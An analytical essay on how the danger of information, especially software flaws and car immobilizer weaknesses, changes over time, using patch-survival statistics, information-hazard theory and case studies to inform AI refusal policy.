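# How the danger of information changes over time, and what that means for AI refusal policy

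## What makes information dangerous, and how can the danger fade?

Suppose someone discovers a flaw in an electronic door lock's software that lets a stranger open the lock from the street. A description of the flaw is useful to burglars. But the manufacturer can fix the software, and as owners install the fix and throw out old locks, the description works on fewer doors, even though it is still accurate. The atomic bomb, by contrast, relies on nuclear fission, in which a heavy atomic nucleus splits and releases energy. No one can change that fact, which is as true today as when it was discovered in 1938.

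The danger of information can fade, as with a flaw in a lock that nobody uses any more, or last, as with the physics of the atomic nucleus. Most information that helps people cause harm lies somewhere between the two, and anyone deciding whether to share it needs some idea of where. Governments, scientific journals and security researchers have long made such decisions. Companies that build AI models now make them too, because people ask the models about software flaws, chemicals and diseases, and a model has to answer or decline. Declining to describe the flaw in the disused lock protects no one and frustrates the student or locksmith who asked. But age alone is a poor guide, since some old information is as dangerous as ever.

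Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against borrowing a rule wholesale from computer security, where people have argued for decades about when to publish a flaw. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, they write, but nobody can assume the same of AI research, and the balance differs between scientific fields. It depends partly on whether adequate defensive measures are possible and partly on whether other people would discover the knowledge independently.

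### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this kind of danger its usual name, "information hazard." Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread. The information may cause the harm itself or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, however damaging. It also excludes harmful commands, such as a dictator's order to invade.

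The definition is very broad. It covers a film review that gives away the ending, and a job applicant who loses out because a rival knew more. AI developers are most concerned with a narrower case, in which information helps one person hurt others. Bostrom's example is a burglar who knows when a family will be home and where it keeps its money.

Bostrom also sorts information hazards by the form the information takes, which has some effect on how the danger changes over time. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help. The details of one lock's software lose their use once the lock is no longer used, but the general idea that such locks can contain such mistakes still applies to the next model. Details about nature do not expire in this way. Bostrom noted in 2011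 that the genomes of smallpox, Ebola and the 1918 influenza virus were already public. He worried about them because machines that make DNA were becoming better and easier to obtain, which could make the same sequences more dangerous.

Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which pointing to a potent piece of information raises the risk even if anyone could already have looked it up. Someone who wants to do harm faces many possible methods, most of them ineffective, and a pointer to an effective one saves a long search. Trying to keep information secret can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a memoir by a former British intelligence officer that Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

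Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to withhold it. Bostrom thinks the best response is often to do nothing, because the benefits of the information far outweigh the risk and because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. He adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

### Refusal policies

A refusal policy consists of the rules, training and filters that determine which requests an AI model declines, answers in part or answers in full. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might build one. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests that could aid large-scale harm. Separate programs, called classifiers, check each request and each answer and block the harmful ones.

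Some developers, including OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publish their rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The version dated October 27 (OpenAI, 2025) includes a rule headed "Don't provide information hazards", which says a model should not give detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. If a subject also has legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions. For example, a model may confirm that the US government regulates the Ebola virus as a select agent, the legal category for the most closely controlled pathogens and toxins, but it should decline to explain how to grow a dangerous quantity of a pathogen from a tiny sample. OpenAI revised the Spec on August 18, 2026, and the summary of changes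 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists no change to this rule. The Spec describes intended behavior, and a given model may fall short of it.

When an AI refuses a request, it withholds text only from the person who asked, and that person can look elsewhere. The refusal does not fix the software in anyone's lock or remove a book from a library. How much good it does therefore depends on where the danger of the information comes from.

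### Four factors

A flaw in software does no damage until someone works out how to use it. The working method is called an exploit, and it is often a small program that other people can run without understanding it. The maker's fix, called a patch, protects only the devices that have it installed. The devices that a flaw can still harm are its exposed targets, a term that also covers people, such as those with no immunity to a disease.

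A simple model of the danger multiplies four quantities:

H(t) = N(t) × a(t) × u(t) × L(t)

Here H(t) is the expected harm per year from a piece of information at time t. Each of the four factors can rise or fall over time.

| Factor | Meaning | What lowers it, for example | What raises it, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, exposed targets | The devices, systems or people that the weakness can still harm | Owners install a patch | The maker sells more units with the same flaw |
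| a, attempts per target | How often in a year someone tries to use the weakness against a given target | Police break up the gang that specializes in it | Someone publishes an exploit that unskilled people can run |
| u, uplift | How much the information raises the chance that an attempt succeeds | Owners add an alarm that stops informed intruders too | Better tools make the information easier to apply |
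| L, loss per success | The average harm when an attempt succeeds | Owners move their valuables to a bank | A hospital fits the lock to its drug store |

An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Suppose 100,000 locks are exposed and burglars attempt one break-in a year for every 100 of them, or 1,000 in total. Knowing about the mistake raises a burglar's chance of success from 5% to 25%, an uplift of 20 percentage points, so the information leads to 200 extra burglaries a year. If each burglary does $5,000 of harm, the total is $1 million a year.

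If half the owners install the patch and the attempts per exposed lock stay the same, the harm falls to $500,000. But the same burglars might seek out the 50,000 locks that are still exposed, which would double the attempts per exposed lock and bring the harm back to $1 million. Because the factors are not independent, counting patched devices is not enough to measure how much the danger has fallen.

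*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models AI-assisted cyberattacks in a similar way. It estimates yearly economic damage from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. It counts attackers, while the formula above counts targets. The two are equivalent here, because attackers times attempts per attacker and targets times attempts per target both give the total number of attempts. Counting targets is more convenient for studying how information ages, because patching and scrapping remove targets but may not change the number of attackers.

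The other difference is that Murray and colleagues use "uplift" more broadly, to cover a larger volume of attacks and the ability to go after bigger and better-defended victims, as well as a better chance of success. In the four-factor formula, volume belongs in *a*, and a change in the choice of victims affects *N* and *L*. Across their nine attack scenarios, all four factors contributed to AI's effect, and no single factor explained most of it. The numbers came from a panel of experts and from language models playing experts, and the team recommends against basing decisions on the exact values. On that evidence, it would be unwise to drop any of the four factors for convenience.

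### Total danger and added danger

The size of the uplift, u, depends on which situations are compared. The total danger of a piece of information is measured by comparing the world as it is with a world in which nobody has the information, as in the lock example. The added danger of one more answer is measured by comparing a person who receives the answer with the same person after a refusal, who still has search engines, books and acquaintances.

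The uplift from a model's answer can be much smaller than the uplift from the information itself. Suppose that 90% of the would-be burglars whom a model refuses find the description of the lock somewhere else. Their average chance of success after a refusal is then 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 5%, or 23%. An answer from the model would have raised it to 25%, so the uplift from the answer is 2 percentage points, a tenth of the uplift from the information. In general, if a share q of refused people find the same information anyway, the answer provides only 1 − q of the full uplift. As the description spreads across the internet, q approaches 1 and the added danger of another answer approaches zero. The total danger does not fall, however, and it may rise as more burglars learn the trick.

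A refusal can reduce only the added danger. It doesn't change how many locks are exposed or what is behind the doors, and it affects only attempts by people who asked the model.

Researchers usually call the added danger "marginal risk". In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing how much risk AI models that anyone can download add to that of technologies people already have. They concluded that existing research was too thin to answer this for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. Clymer and colleagues estimate the marginal risk of a whole AI assistant by taking the risk with the assistant in use, safeguards included, and subtracting the risk that would exist without it. The risk without the assistant is hard to estimate in practice because a developer rarely knows what a refused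 user does next.

OpenAI relies on this reasoning in one narrow case. A model may translate, summarize or reformat dangerous text that the user has supplied, because OpenAI argues that a person who already has the text gains very little from a new version. The model may not fill in missing parts or correct errors. This limit is sensible because completed or corrected instructions can be much more useful than the ones the user already had.

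Likewise, a model can add danger even when all the information it provides is already public. It can collect scattered facts, put them in order and answer follow-up questions for a person who could in principle have found everything alone but might never have managed it. An adversary can also learn from further discussion of a public idea that the idea is worth pursuing, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. This raises a as well as u in the formula.

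Small increases in risk can also add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, warns of a "boiling frog" scenario in which developers accept a series of slight increases in marginal risk, each measured against the technology just before it, until the total risk is unacceptable. It proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first and comparing every increase with that level.

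A refusal can lose its purpose in two ways. The information may have become so easy to find that an answer adds almost nothing, or the total danger may have faded. Checking for the first means testing how easily ordinary people find the information, while checking for the second means measuring how much danger remains, for example by counting the vulnerable locks still in use.

### Half-life

The fading of total danger is easiest to describe with a term from physics. The half-life of a radioactive substance is the time in which half of it decays, and the hazard half-life of a piece of information is the time in which the expected harm from it falls by half. If the fall is exponential, meaning that the harm shrinks by the same proportion in every year, then

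H(t) = H₀ × 2^(−t/T)

where H₀ is the harm at the start and T is the half-life. After one half-life, half the danger remains. After two, a quarter remains, and after ten, about a thousandth.

Several processes usually act at once. Suppose one of them alone would give a half-life of T₁ and another alone would give T₂. Because the model multiplies its factors, the combined effect is

2^(−t/T₁) × 2^(−t/T₂) = 2^(−t × (1/T₁ + 1/T₂))

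which is again an exponential fall, with a half-life T that satisfies

1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂

When two processes reduce the danger at once, their rates of decay add, rather than their half-lives. In the door lock example, if owners replace half of the old locks every 15 years and the patch reaches half of the remaining unpatched locks every year, the combined half-life T is given by 1/T = 1/15 + 1/1 = 16/15. T is therefore 15/16 of a year, or about 11 months, which is only slightly shorter than the half-life from patching alone. After five years, replacement alone would leave 79% of the locks exposed, while replacement and patching together would leave about 2.5%.

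The formula also works for growth if we treat a doubling time as a negative half-life. Suppose the number of exposed targets halves every 4 years while attempts per target double every 2 years. The rates are 1/4 and −1/2, which sum to −1/4, so the danger doubles every 4 years. After 4 years, there are half as many targets and each faces four times as many attempts, which doubles the total. Information can therefore become more dangerous while its targets are disappearing. A factor that does not change has a rate of zero and drops out of the sum. For a fact of nature with no defense against it, every rate may be zero or negative, in which case the danger has no half-life.

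Real danger need not fall exponentially, and the only way to tell whether it does in a given case is to fit a curve to data on the number of targets still exposed. A recall can remove most of the danger in a week. The decline can also slow over time, because people differ in how quickly they protect themselves. Suppose that 80% of lock owners are diligent and the other 20% never install the patch. If half of the diligent owners who are still unprotected install it each month, the number of exposed locks halves in about six weeks and halves again after another eleven. It never halves a third time, because the 20% who don't install the patch remain exposed.

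## How long does a software flaw stay dangerous after it is patched?

In the four-factor formula, the number of exposed targets (N) falls as owners install a patch. But releasing the patch can also raise the attempts on each target (a), because it shows attackers where the flaw was. The danger may therefore grow for the first days or weeks. It then falls, quickly at first and later very slowly, and attackers still find unpatched machines ten years after the patch.

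### PHP2Shell

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. On October 21, 2026, the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, released emergency patches for two flaws that had been in the code for more than a decade. An attacker who combined them could run programs on a web server without logging in. Security researchers called the pair PHP2Shell.

The flaws became more dangerous over time. Researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so nobody fixed them, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reported that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem for two years. Earlier in 2026, a security team called Calif used AI to help build working exploits. The flawed code had not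 changed, but a description that gave an attacker almost nothing in 2024 became valuable once someone had worked out the next step.

Calif told the Foundation privately, and over the following months the largest web-hosting companies received fixes before the public did. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the product's maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The early fixes lowered *N* before *a* could rise much.

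The details mostly stayed secret until the release. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects dated reports from companies that were watching for attacks. Amazon, which runs decoy servers to attract intruders, recorded an attempt on October 17, four days before the release. Someone had either obtained the details or found the flaws independently. Amazon saw more attempts in the last hours before the release, apparently from several groups, but could not tell whether any would have worked on a real system. By October 24, another researcher's decoys had recorded a confirmed success. On October 25, the security company Dream found traces of a campaign that had taken control of 25 servers by combining PHP2Shell with another flaw.

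Observers disagreed about the scale of the attacks. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity soon after the release, while the security company Wiz saw only a limited number of attempts in its own monitoring. The wave of break-ins that many had feared did not come, at least in October (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Whittaker credits both the coordinated disclosure and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. Tsai quotes one explanation, that the method worked on quiet test machines but seldom on busy public servers. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The outcome alone can't settle that, because either good preparation or a difficult exploit would have led to few break-ins.

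The October patches did not protect every server, because they covered only PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5 and, as Arghire noted, many servers run outdated versions. On November 23, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw that reopened the same route. Some servers with October's patches were presumably exposed again, although anyone counting installed patches would have classed them as safe.

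### Why the danger can rise at first

Anyone can compare the code before and after a public patch, and the difference points to the mistake. This happened quickly with a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, in July 2026. Patchstack, which sells protection for WordPress sites, reported that the fix appeared in WordPress's public code about an hour and a half before the official release on July 17. Its sensors detected the first real attempts to exploit the flaw about 90 minutes after the release. ELLIO, another security company, reported in *wp2shell in the wild* that widespread attacks followed in less than two days, and attributed the speed to people reading the fix. WordPress forced automatic updates on the sites that supported them, which was probably the only way to reach many owners in time.

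An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one skilled group knows about a flaw before the patch, and each unpatched server faces 50 times as many attacks once the patch is out. If owners patch a third of the servers in the first week and nothing else changes, the expected harm at the end of that week is 50 × 2/3, or about 33 times the pre-patch level. If attacks continue at that rate, the danger returns to the pre-patch level only when 98% of servers have the patch. A refusal policy that allowed an AI to explain a flaw as soon as a patch existed would therefore allow it when the danger was highest.

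The size of the rise depends on how many people already knew about a flaw. Attackers were exploiting one in cPanel, a program for managing web-hosting accounts, before its maker published a warning on April 28, 2026. Webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports that one hosting company saw attempts as early as February 23. In such a case, the patch gives existing attackers no new information, but it does inform others.

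The cPanel case also shows how fast exposure can shrink when a few large companies control many of the machines. webhosting.today's *CVE-2026-41940 live cPanel authentication bypass active exploitation and what comes next* (2026) reports that the number of internet addresses attackers had probably compromised fell from 44,000 on April 30 to about 2,000 on May 4, as the major hosting companies finished patching. The number halved roughly every 21 hours. It is only an indirect measure of danger, since it leaves out machines that were exposed but not compromised.

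### From the patch to the last machine

Most flaws affect machines with many different owners, and the danger from those flaws takes much longer to decline. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) traces one such flaw, Follina, in a Microsoft support tool, from the first attacks to a year after its disclosure in 2022. Qualys sells software for finding and fixing flaws, so it can see how long its customers' machines stay exposed.

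Attackers were exploiting Follina 30 days before its disclosure, while the average affected organization had about 400 exposed machines and no way to fix them. After disclosure, 79% of the machines were still exposed at one week, 57% at two weeks and 42% at 23 days. About 90 machines were still exposed on day 55, 65 on day 91 and 15 after a year. The number of exposed machines halved in less than three weeks, then halved again in about a month. After day 55, it halved about every four months on average.

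The attackers changed as the number of targets fell. Groups linked to China used Follina first, against Tibetan organizations and others. Russian military intelligence used it against more than 500 Ukrainian targets in the weeks after disclosure. Ordinary criminals and ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, began using it later. The owners of the last 15 machines therefore faced a wider range of attackers than the owners of the first 400.

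Qualys measures total exposure by adding up the days each machine stayed exposed. For the average organization this came to about 33,000 machine-days. About 36% of them fell before disclosure, 19% in the first 23 days after it, and 44% after that, when owners had already protected more than half of the machines. The measure treats every day as equally dangerous, which is unlikely to be right given how the attackers changed.

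### A billion records

Follina was a famous flaw, so others may have aged differently. The broadest evidence is in the 2026 edition of the *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services. Qualys supplied Verizon with 1.01 billion records from the four years to October 2025. Each record tracks one flaw on one machine, a combination Qualys calls an instance.

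All the records concern known-exploited flaws, meaning those listed in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalog of flaws that have been used in real attacks. Qualys plotted a survival curve, which shows the share of instances still unfixed at each point after CISA added the flaw to its catalog.

| Days after CISA listed the flaw | Still open, year to October 2024 | Still open, year to October 2025 |
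|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

According to Verizon's report (p. 18, as cited in CISO Platform's *Verizon DBIR 2026*, 2026), 60% to 70% of instances were still open after seven days, and in 2025, 35% were still open at day 28. The day-7 range matches the four yearly figures in Qualys's curve, which run from 60.0% to 70.7%. If the days are counted from when an organization's own scanner first detects the flaw, the share open at day 7 in the latest year is somewhat lower, at 60.2%.

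The closure rate, the speed at which exposed targets become protected, drops over time, so the danger does not fall exponentially. In the three weeks after day 7, owners fixed about half of the instances that were still open. In the last six months of the year, they fixed only a third of the rest. Between day 280 and day 364, the open share fell from 9.7% to 9.0%, and at that pace it would take about two years to halve. The final 9%, about 47 million instances, is the permanent remainder, the share that nobody protected within the period measured. Owners will eventually patch or scrap some of those machines. A single half-life fitted to the first month would badly underestimate how many are left.

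The curve also worsened even though owners were not working more slowly. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a summary by the head of Qualys's research unit (Abbasi, 2026), reports that the number of instances rose 78% in a year, from 296 million to 527 million, while the median time to close one stayed the same. Organizations fixed more than ever but fell further behind. The half-life of a flaw therefore depends partly on the flaw and partly on how busy organizations are when it appears, so past cases are an imperfect guide to the next one.

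There are several reasons to be cautious about the 9%. Qualys only sees machines whose owners pay to scan them, and it left out records that owners had marked as ignored. Machines that nobody scans are probably in worse shape, so the remainder across the whole internet may be larger. Qualys also warns that it had less time to observe flaws listed late in the year, which makes the end of the curve look slightly better than it should. Its publication also gives inconsistent figures. The main text puts 12% of critical flaws still open 90 days after listing in the calendar year 2025, while the appendix for Verizon gives 21% at day 91 for a year ending two months earlier. Qualys says that small differences between the two are to be expected, but a gap of nine percentage points is not small.

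The curve starts when CISA lists a flaw. CISA does this when it has evidence of attacks, which may be long after the patch came out. Owners had fixed 12% of the latest year's instances before the listing, and these count as closed on day 0. A curve that started at the patch's release would have a different shape and, for flaws that CISA listed late, a longer tail.

### Nine days and 43 days

Verizon and Qualys also report median patching times that seem to conflict. Verizon found that flaws in CISA's catalog took a median of 43 days to be "fully patched", up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026). Qualys found a median of 9 days from detection to closure.

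The two medians measure different things. Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while Verizon's wording implies that it counts a flaw as fully patched only when an organization has fixed every affected machine. Suppose a company has 21 affected machines and fixes the eleventh on day 9 and the last on day 43. Its median time per machine is 9 days, but it needed 43 days to patch the flaw fully.

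Qualys's median also omits instances that are still open, but including them would raise it by only a few days. Owners closed 91% of instances in the latest year, half of them within 9 days of detection. About 54% of all instances were therefore still open at day 9, which is consistent with the 60% open at day 7. Most of the difference between 9 and 43 days comes from waiting for the slowest machines.

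Even 43 days overstates how quickly flaws are usually fixed. CyberScoop reports that among the more than 13,000 organizations Verizon studied, only 26% of the catalog's flaws were fully remediated in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The 43 days is presumably the median for only the cases that were finished, since a median over all cases would require at least half of them to be finished. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (scaveza, 2026) says that Tenable, as well as Qualys, contributed data to the report.

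Some kinds of machines tend to take longer to patch than others. Qualys looked more closely at 52 well-documented flaws and found that laptops and other machines used directly by staff had median patching times below 14 days, because organizations can update them automatically. A flaw in Cisco's networking software took a median of 232 days. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a toolkit for building business software, the median was 49 days and the average 266. Updating such systems can mean switching off something the whole company depends on.

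### When attackers arrive

The harm to unpatched machines depends on when attackers reach them, and published figures for that timing differ even more widely. Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business, estimates that the mean time from a patch to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024. Its *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimated −7 days for 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, exploitation began before the patch was released.

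VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a less alarming picture. VulnCheck, which sells information about exploits, keeps its own catalog of known-exploited flaws and added 495 of them in the first half of 2026. For each, it measured the time from the publication of the flaw's public record to the earliest evidence of exploitation:

| First evidence of exploitation | Share of the 495 flaws |
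|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 32% |
| 1 to 4 years later | 19% |
| More than 4 years later | 11% |

The median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Evidence of an attack can surface late, so some of these attacks may have begun before the dates VulnCheck lists.

The figures differ partly because Mandiant reports a mean and VulnCheck a median. A few flaws exploited long before disclosure can pull a mean below zero. Among the 52 flaws that Qualys studied, for example, attackers exploited one in Windows 182 days before disclosure and one in the file-compression program WinRAR 110 days before. But this can't explain the whole difference. The flaws on VulnCheck's list that attackers exploited late would alone raise its mean by more than 260 days. To bring that mean down to −7 days, attackers would have had to exploit the earliest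 23% an average of more than three years before publication.

The two companies must therefore be looking at different sets of flaws. They also measure time differently, with Mandiant counting from the patch and VulnCheck from publication. Mandiant mainly investigates serious intrusions, in which skilled attackers often use flaws that nobody else knows about. VulnCheck adds any flaw with new evidence of exploitation to its list, including old flaws and many in small WordPress add-ons. Mandiant's mean is useful to a defender who wants to know whether patching quickly is enough. VulnCheck's list is the better guide to how long a flaw's details stay dangerous, because it includes the flaws that attackers ignored for years.

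Both companies profit when customers worry about attacks, as do Qualys, Tenable, Patchstack and ELLIO. Qualys uses its survival curve to recommend automated patching, which it sells. That is a reason for caution about its conclusions, but less so about its counts, which come with stated methods and limits. VulnCheck concluded, against its commercial interest, that fears about AI-discovered flaws were greater than the evidence supported.

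### Old flaws and unsupported devices

Attacks on a flaw may start late and then continue for a very long time. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, ranked the flaws that attackers targeted most in 2025. React2Shell, which ranked first, had been public for only three weeks at the end of the year, while the seventh flaw had been public for 12 years. Of the 100 most-targeted flaws, 32% were at least ten years old, according to Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used software component, was still in the top ten. Companies often don't know that a program they use contains such a component, or can't replace it without breaking the program.

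Talos ranked flaws by how often attackers try to exploit them, whether or not the attempts succeed. Sending an old exploit to millions of addresses costs almost nothing, so criminals may keep doing it even if it rarely works. The ranking is good evidence that attackers still target some old flaws often, but it includes no estimate of how many exposed machines are left.

Nearly 40% of the most-targeted flaws affected end-of-life devices, which their makers no longer support. A newly discovered flaw in such a device usually has no patch, so the danger falls only as owners replace their devices. In the door-lock example, this would lengthen the half-life from 11 months to 15 years.

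In 2026, CISA issued binding directives to federal civilian agencies on both slow patching and unsupported devices. BOD 26-04 calls for patching in as little as three days in the most urgent cases. Urgency depends partly on whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and whether the machine is reachable from the internet. BOD 26-02 covers unsupported devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and firewalls, for which a patching deadline would achieve little. Verizon's data end in October 2025, too early to show whether either directive is working. But a three-day deadline is demanding, since most organizations' machines are still vulnerable after seven days.

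Attackers can also return to a flaw they seemed to have abandoned, so a year without attacks is weak evidence that the flaw is no longer dangerous. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic across the internet, found that 40% of the flaws attackers exploited in 2024 dated from 2020 or earlier, 10% from 2016 or earlier, and some from the late 1990s (*Old Vulnerabilities Among the Most Widely Exploited*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). Noah Stone of GreyNoise sorts flaws that revive after a dormant period into three patterns, which the company calls "utility", "periodic" and "black swan". Black swan flaws are the least predictable, and nearly 70% of them affect edge devices such as routers.

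How long a flaw stays dangerous is only a limited guide for an AI developer judging how much danger a model's explanation would add. A flaw that attackers have used for ten years still causes harm, but many of them already have a working exploit, so another explanation may add little danger. It may add more for an old flaw that nobody has exploited yet, because a model could supply the missing step.

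### The flaws that nobody attacks

All of this evidence comes from a small minority of flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited was 1.4% of the number published, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Many of the newly listed flaws are old, so the ratio compares two different groups, but it gives the right order of magnitude. In February 2026, CISA's stricter catalog held 1,517 of the 315,354 flaws published by then, or 0.48%, according to Qualys.

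AI has so far increased the number of known flaws more than the share that attackers exploit. VulnCheck examined 1,061 flaws found with AI assistance and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for flaws in general. However, many of the 1,061 flaws were recent, and attackers may still exploit more of them.

For the great majority of flaws, a appears close to zero from the start, and the expected harm is small even if nobody installs the patch. A refusal policy that assumed every flaw would be like Follina would block a lot of harmless discussion. But the figures count only reported attacks, so the true share of flaws that are attacked is higher by an unknown amount. Also, nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous few in advance. In 2024, for example, the bugs behind PHP2Shell seemed to belong to the harmless majority.

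## What happened to the danger of weak car immobilizers?

Theft claims for vulnerable Hyundai and Kia cars in the United States fell by about 70% in a year and a half, while millions of those cars remained on the road without a fix. The drop is surprising because a car usually keeps the security it had when it left the factory. A software company can often send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but fixing a car may take a visit to a dealer or a new part. Without a fix, the flaw lasts for the life of the car, so you would expect information about how to defeat the car's security to stay dangerous for many years.

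Those cars lacked an immobilizer, a device that stops the engine from starting unless the car detects the right code from a chip in the key. With an immobilizer, a thief who breaks a window still can't drive away. An earlier dispute over a scientific paper involved cars that had immobilizers, but weak ones.

### The Megamos Crypto paper

In 2012, three researchers found a serious weakness in Megamos Crypto, an immobilizer system that Volkswagen had installed in millions of cars. Most Audi, Fiat, Honda and Volvo cars used it too. According to Communications of the ACM, the French company Thales had created the system's secret algorithm in the mid-1990s. The researchers told the chip's Swiss maker in November 2012 and planned to publish at a conference the following August. That gave the maker nine months, three more than researchers usually allowed for hardware. Volkswagen learned of the planned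 paper in May 2013 and sued in London to stop publication.

On June 25, 2013, the High Court granted an interim injunction, a temporary order that applies until a full trial. According to a lawyer's commentary, *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), Mr Justice Birss thought Volkswagen and Thales would probably win at trial, because the researchers had extracted the algorithm from a €1,000 car-repair program whose origins he considered "murky", and had done little to check whether its makers had obtained the algorithm legitimately. He then weighed academic free speech against "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars", and decided that the cars' security mattered more.

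The order allowed the researchers to publish an edited version, but they withdrew the paper. One of them gave a talk at the conference that left out the paper's technical core. The University of Birmingham, where another of them worked, was "disappointed with the judgment" but agreed to defer publication, according to Security Magazine's *Paper on Volkswagen Anti-Theft Chip Vulnerability Held*.

*Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2013) appeared as a short notice of the injunction and a cryptographic hash of the final text, in place of the full paper. A hash is a string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody can work backward from the string to the text. The researchers could therefore keep the text secret and still prove later what they had written in 2013. This protected their claim to the discovery, which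 removed one reason to publish quickly.

The full paper came out in August 2015 with one sentence removed. In its abstract, Verdult and colleagues still describe the cipher as published in full, so the deletion seems to have hidden little of what the injunction had covered. Conference organizers King and Henderson wrote in *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair* that the paper was still "important and relevant" after two years.

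### What two years of delay bought

Cars disappear slowly. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) puts the yearly scrappage rate at 4.5% of the 289 million light vehicles on American roads. If owners scrap 4.5% of the exposed cars each year, the share left after *t* years is 0.955^t, and the half-life is

T = ln(0.5) / ln(0.955) ≈ 15 years

At this rate, 91% of the cars remain after two years. The rate is an average for American vehicles of all ages. Few owners scrap a nearly new car, so the newest cars with Megamos probably disappeared more slowly. If carmakers kept fitting the chip to new cars, the number of exposed cars may have grown.

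The same arithmetic limits how much harm a court can prevent by delaying publication. If publication causes harm each year in proportion to the number of exposed cars, a two-year delay prevents only the harm of the first two years, about 9% of the total over the cars' lifetime. The court would have had to keep the paper secret for 15 years to prevent half of the harm.

A delay can do more good if someone uses it to make repairs. SOLV, a Dutch law firm, quotes the end of the paper, where the researchers write that they understood "measures have been taken" against two attacks that worked when the key's chip was badly configured. The lawsuit concerned the algorithm, not these attacks, and fixing a weak algorithm in a car already sold would presumably mean replacing hardware.

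Volkswagen could argue that the details should stay secret because an owner who read the paper could do little about the weakness. Verdult (2015), one of the researchers, writes that once the workings of such a secret system come out, the first published attack often follows within weeks. He meant this as a criticism of designs that depend on secrecy, but it also helps Volkswagen's case because it suggests that publishing an algorithm can speed up attacks. *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* sides with the judge, on the grounds that Volkswagen and Thales knew about the weakness and could fix it.

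The researchers' side, however, thought criminals might already know about the weakness. Verdult says the research was prompted by a strong suspicion that thieves were using "car diagnostic" devices to start cars without a genuine key. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, objected that the injunction would not stop the criminals and would leave honest people ignorant of the problem. Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson of Royal Holloway, whose analysis Communications of the ACM summarizes, thought the judge had misunderstood responsible disclosure. In 2008, a Dutch court facing a similar choice had allowed publication of a paper on flaws in a chip for public-transport cards.

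Both arguments depend on how many thieves could defeat the system before August 2015 and how many more could afterward. Nobody seems to have published those numbers. If thieves already had working devices, the paper added little danger and the delay prevented little harm. If they did not, the delay kept a useful description from them for two years, but the paper was then published while nine in ten cars were still exposed. Either way, the two years make more sense as time for repairs than as time for the danger to fade.

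### Hyundai and Kia

Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars without immobilizers in the United States from model years 2011 to 2022. IIHS, an American road-safety organization funded by insurers, reports in *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) that immobilizers were standard on 17% of the two companies' 2011 models, compared with 92% of other brands' models. The same Hyundai and Kia models had immobilizers in Canada and Europe.

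For most of a decade, this made little visible difference. Before 2020, theft claims for these cars were close to the national average, so anyone measuring the danger by claims in 2019 would have found almost none. Claims began to rise in mid-2020. By the second half of 2023, the theft claim rate for Hyundai and Kia vehicles was more than 11 times its rate in the first half of 2020, and more than 8 times the rate for other brands.

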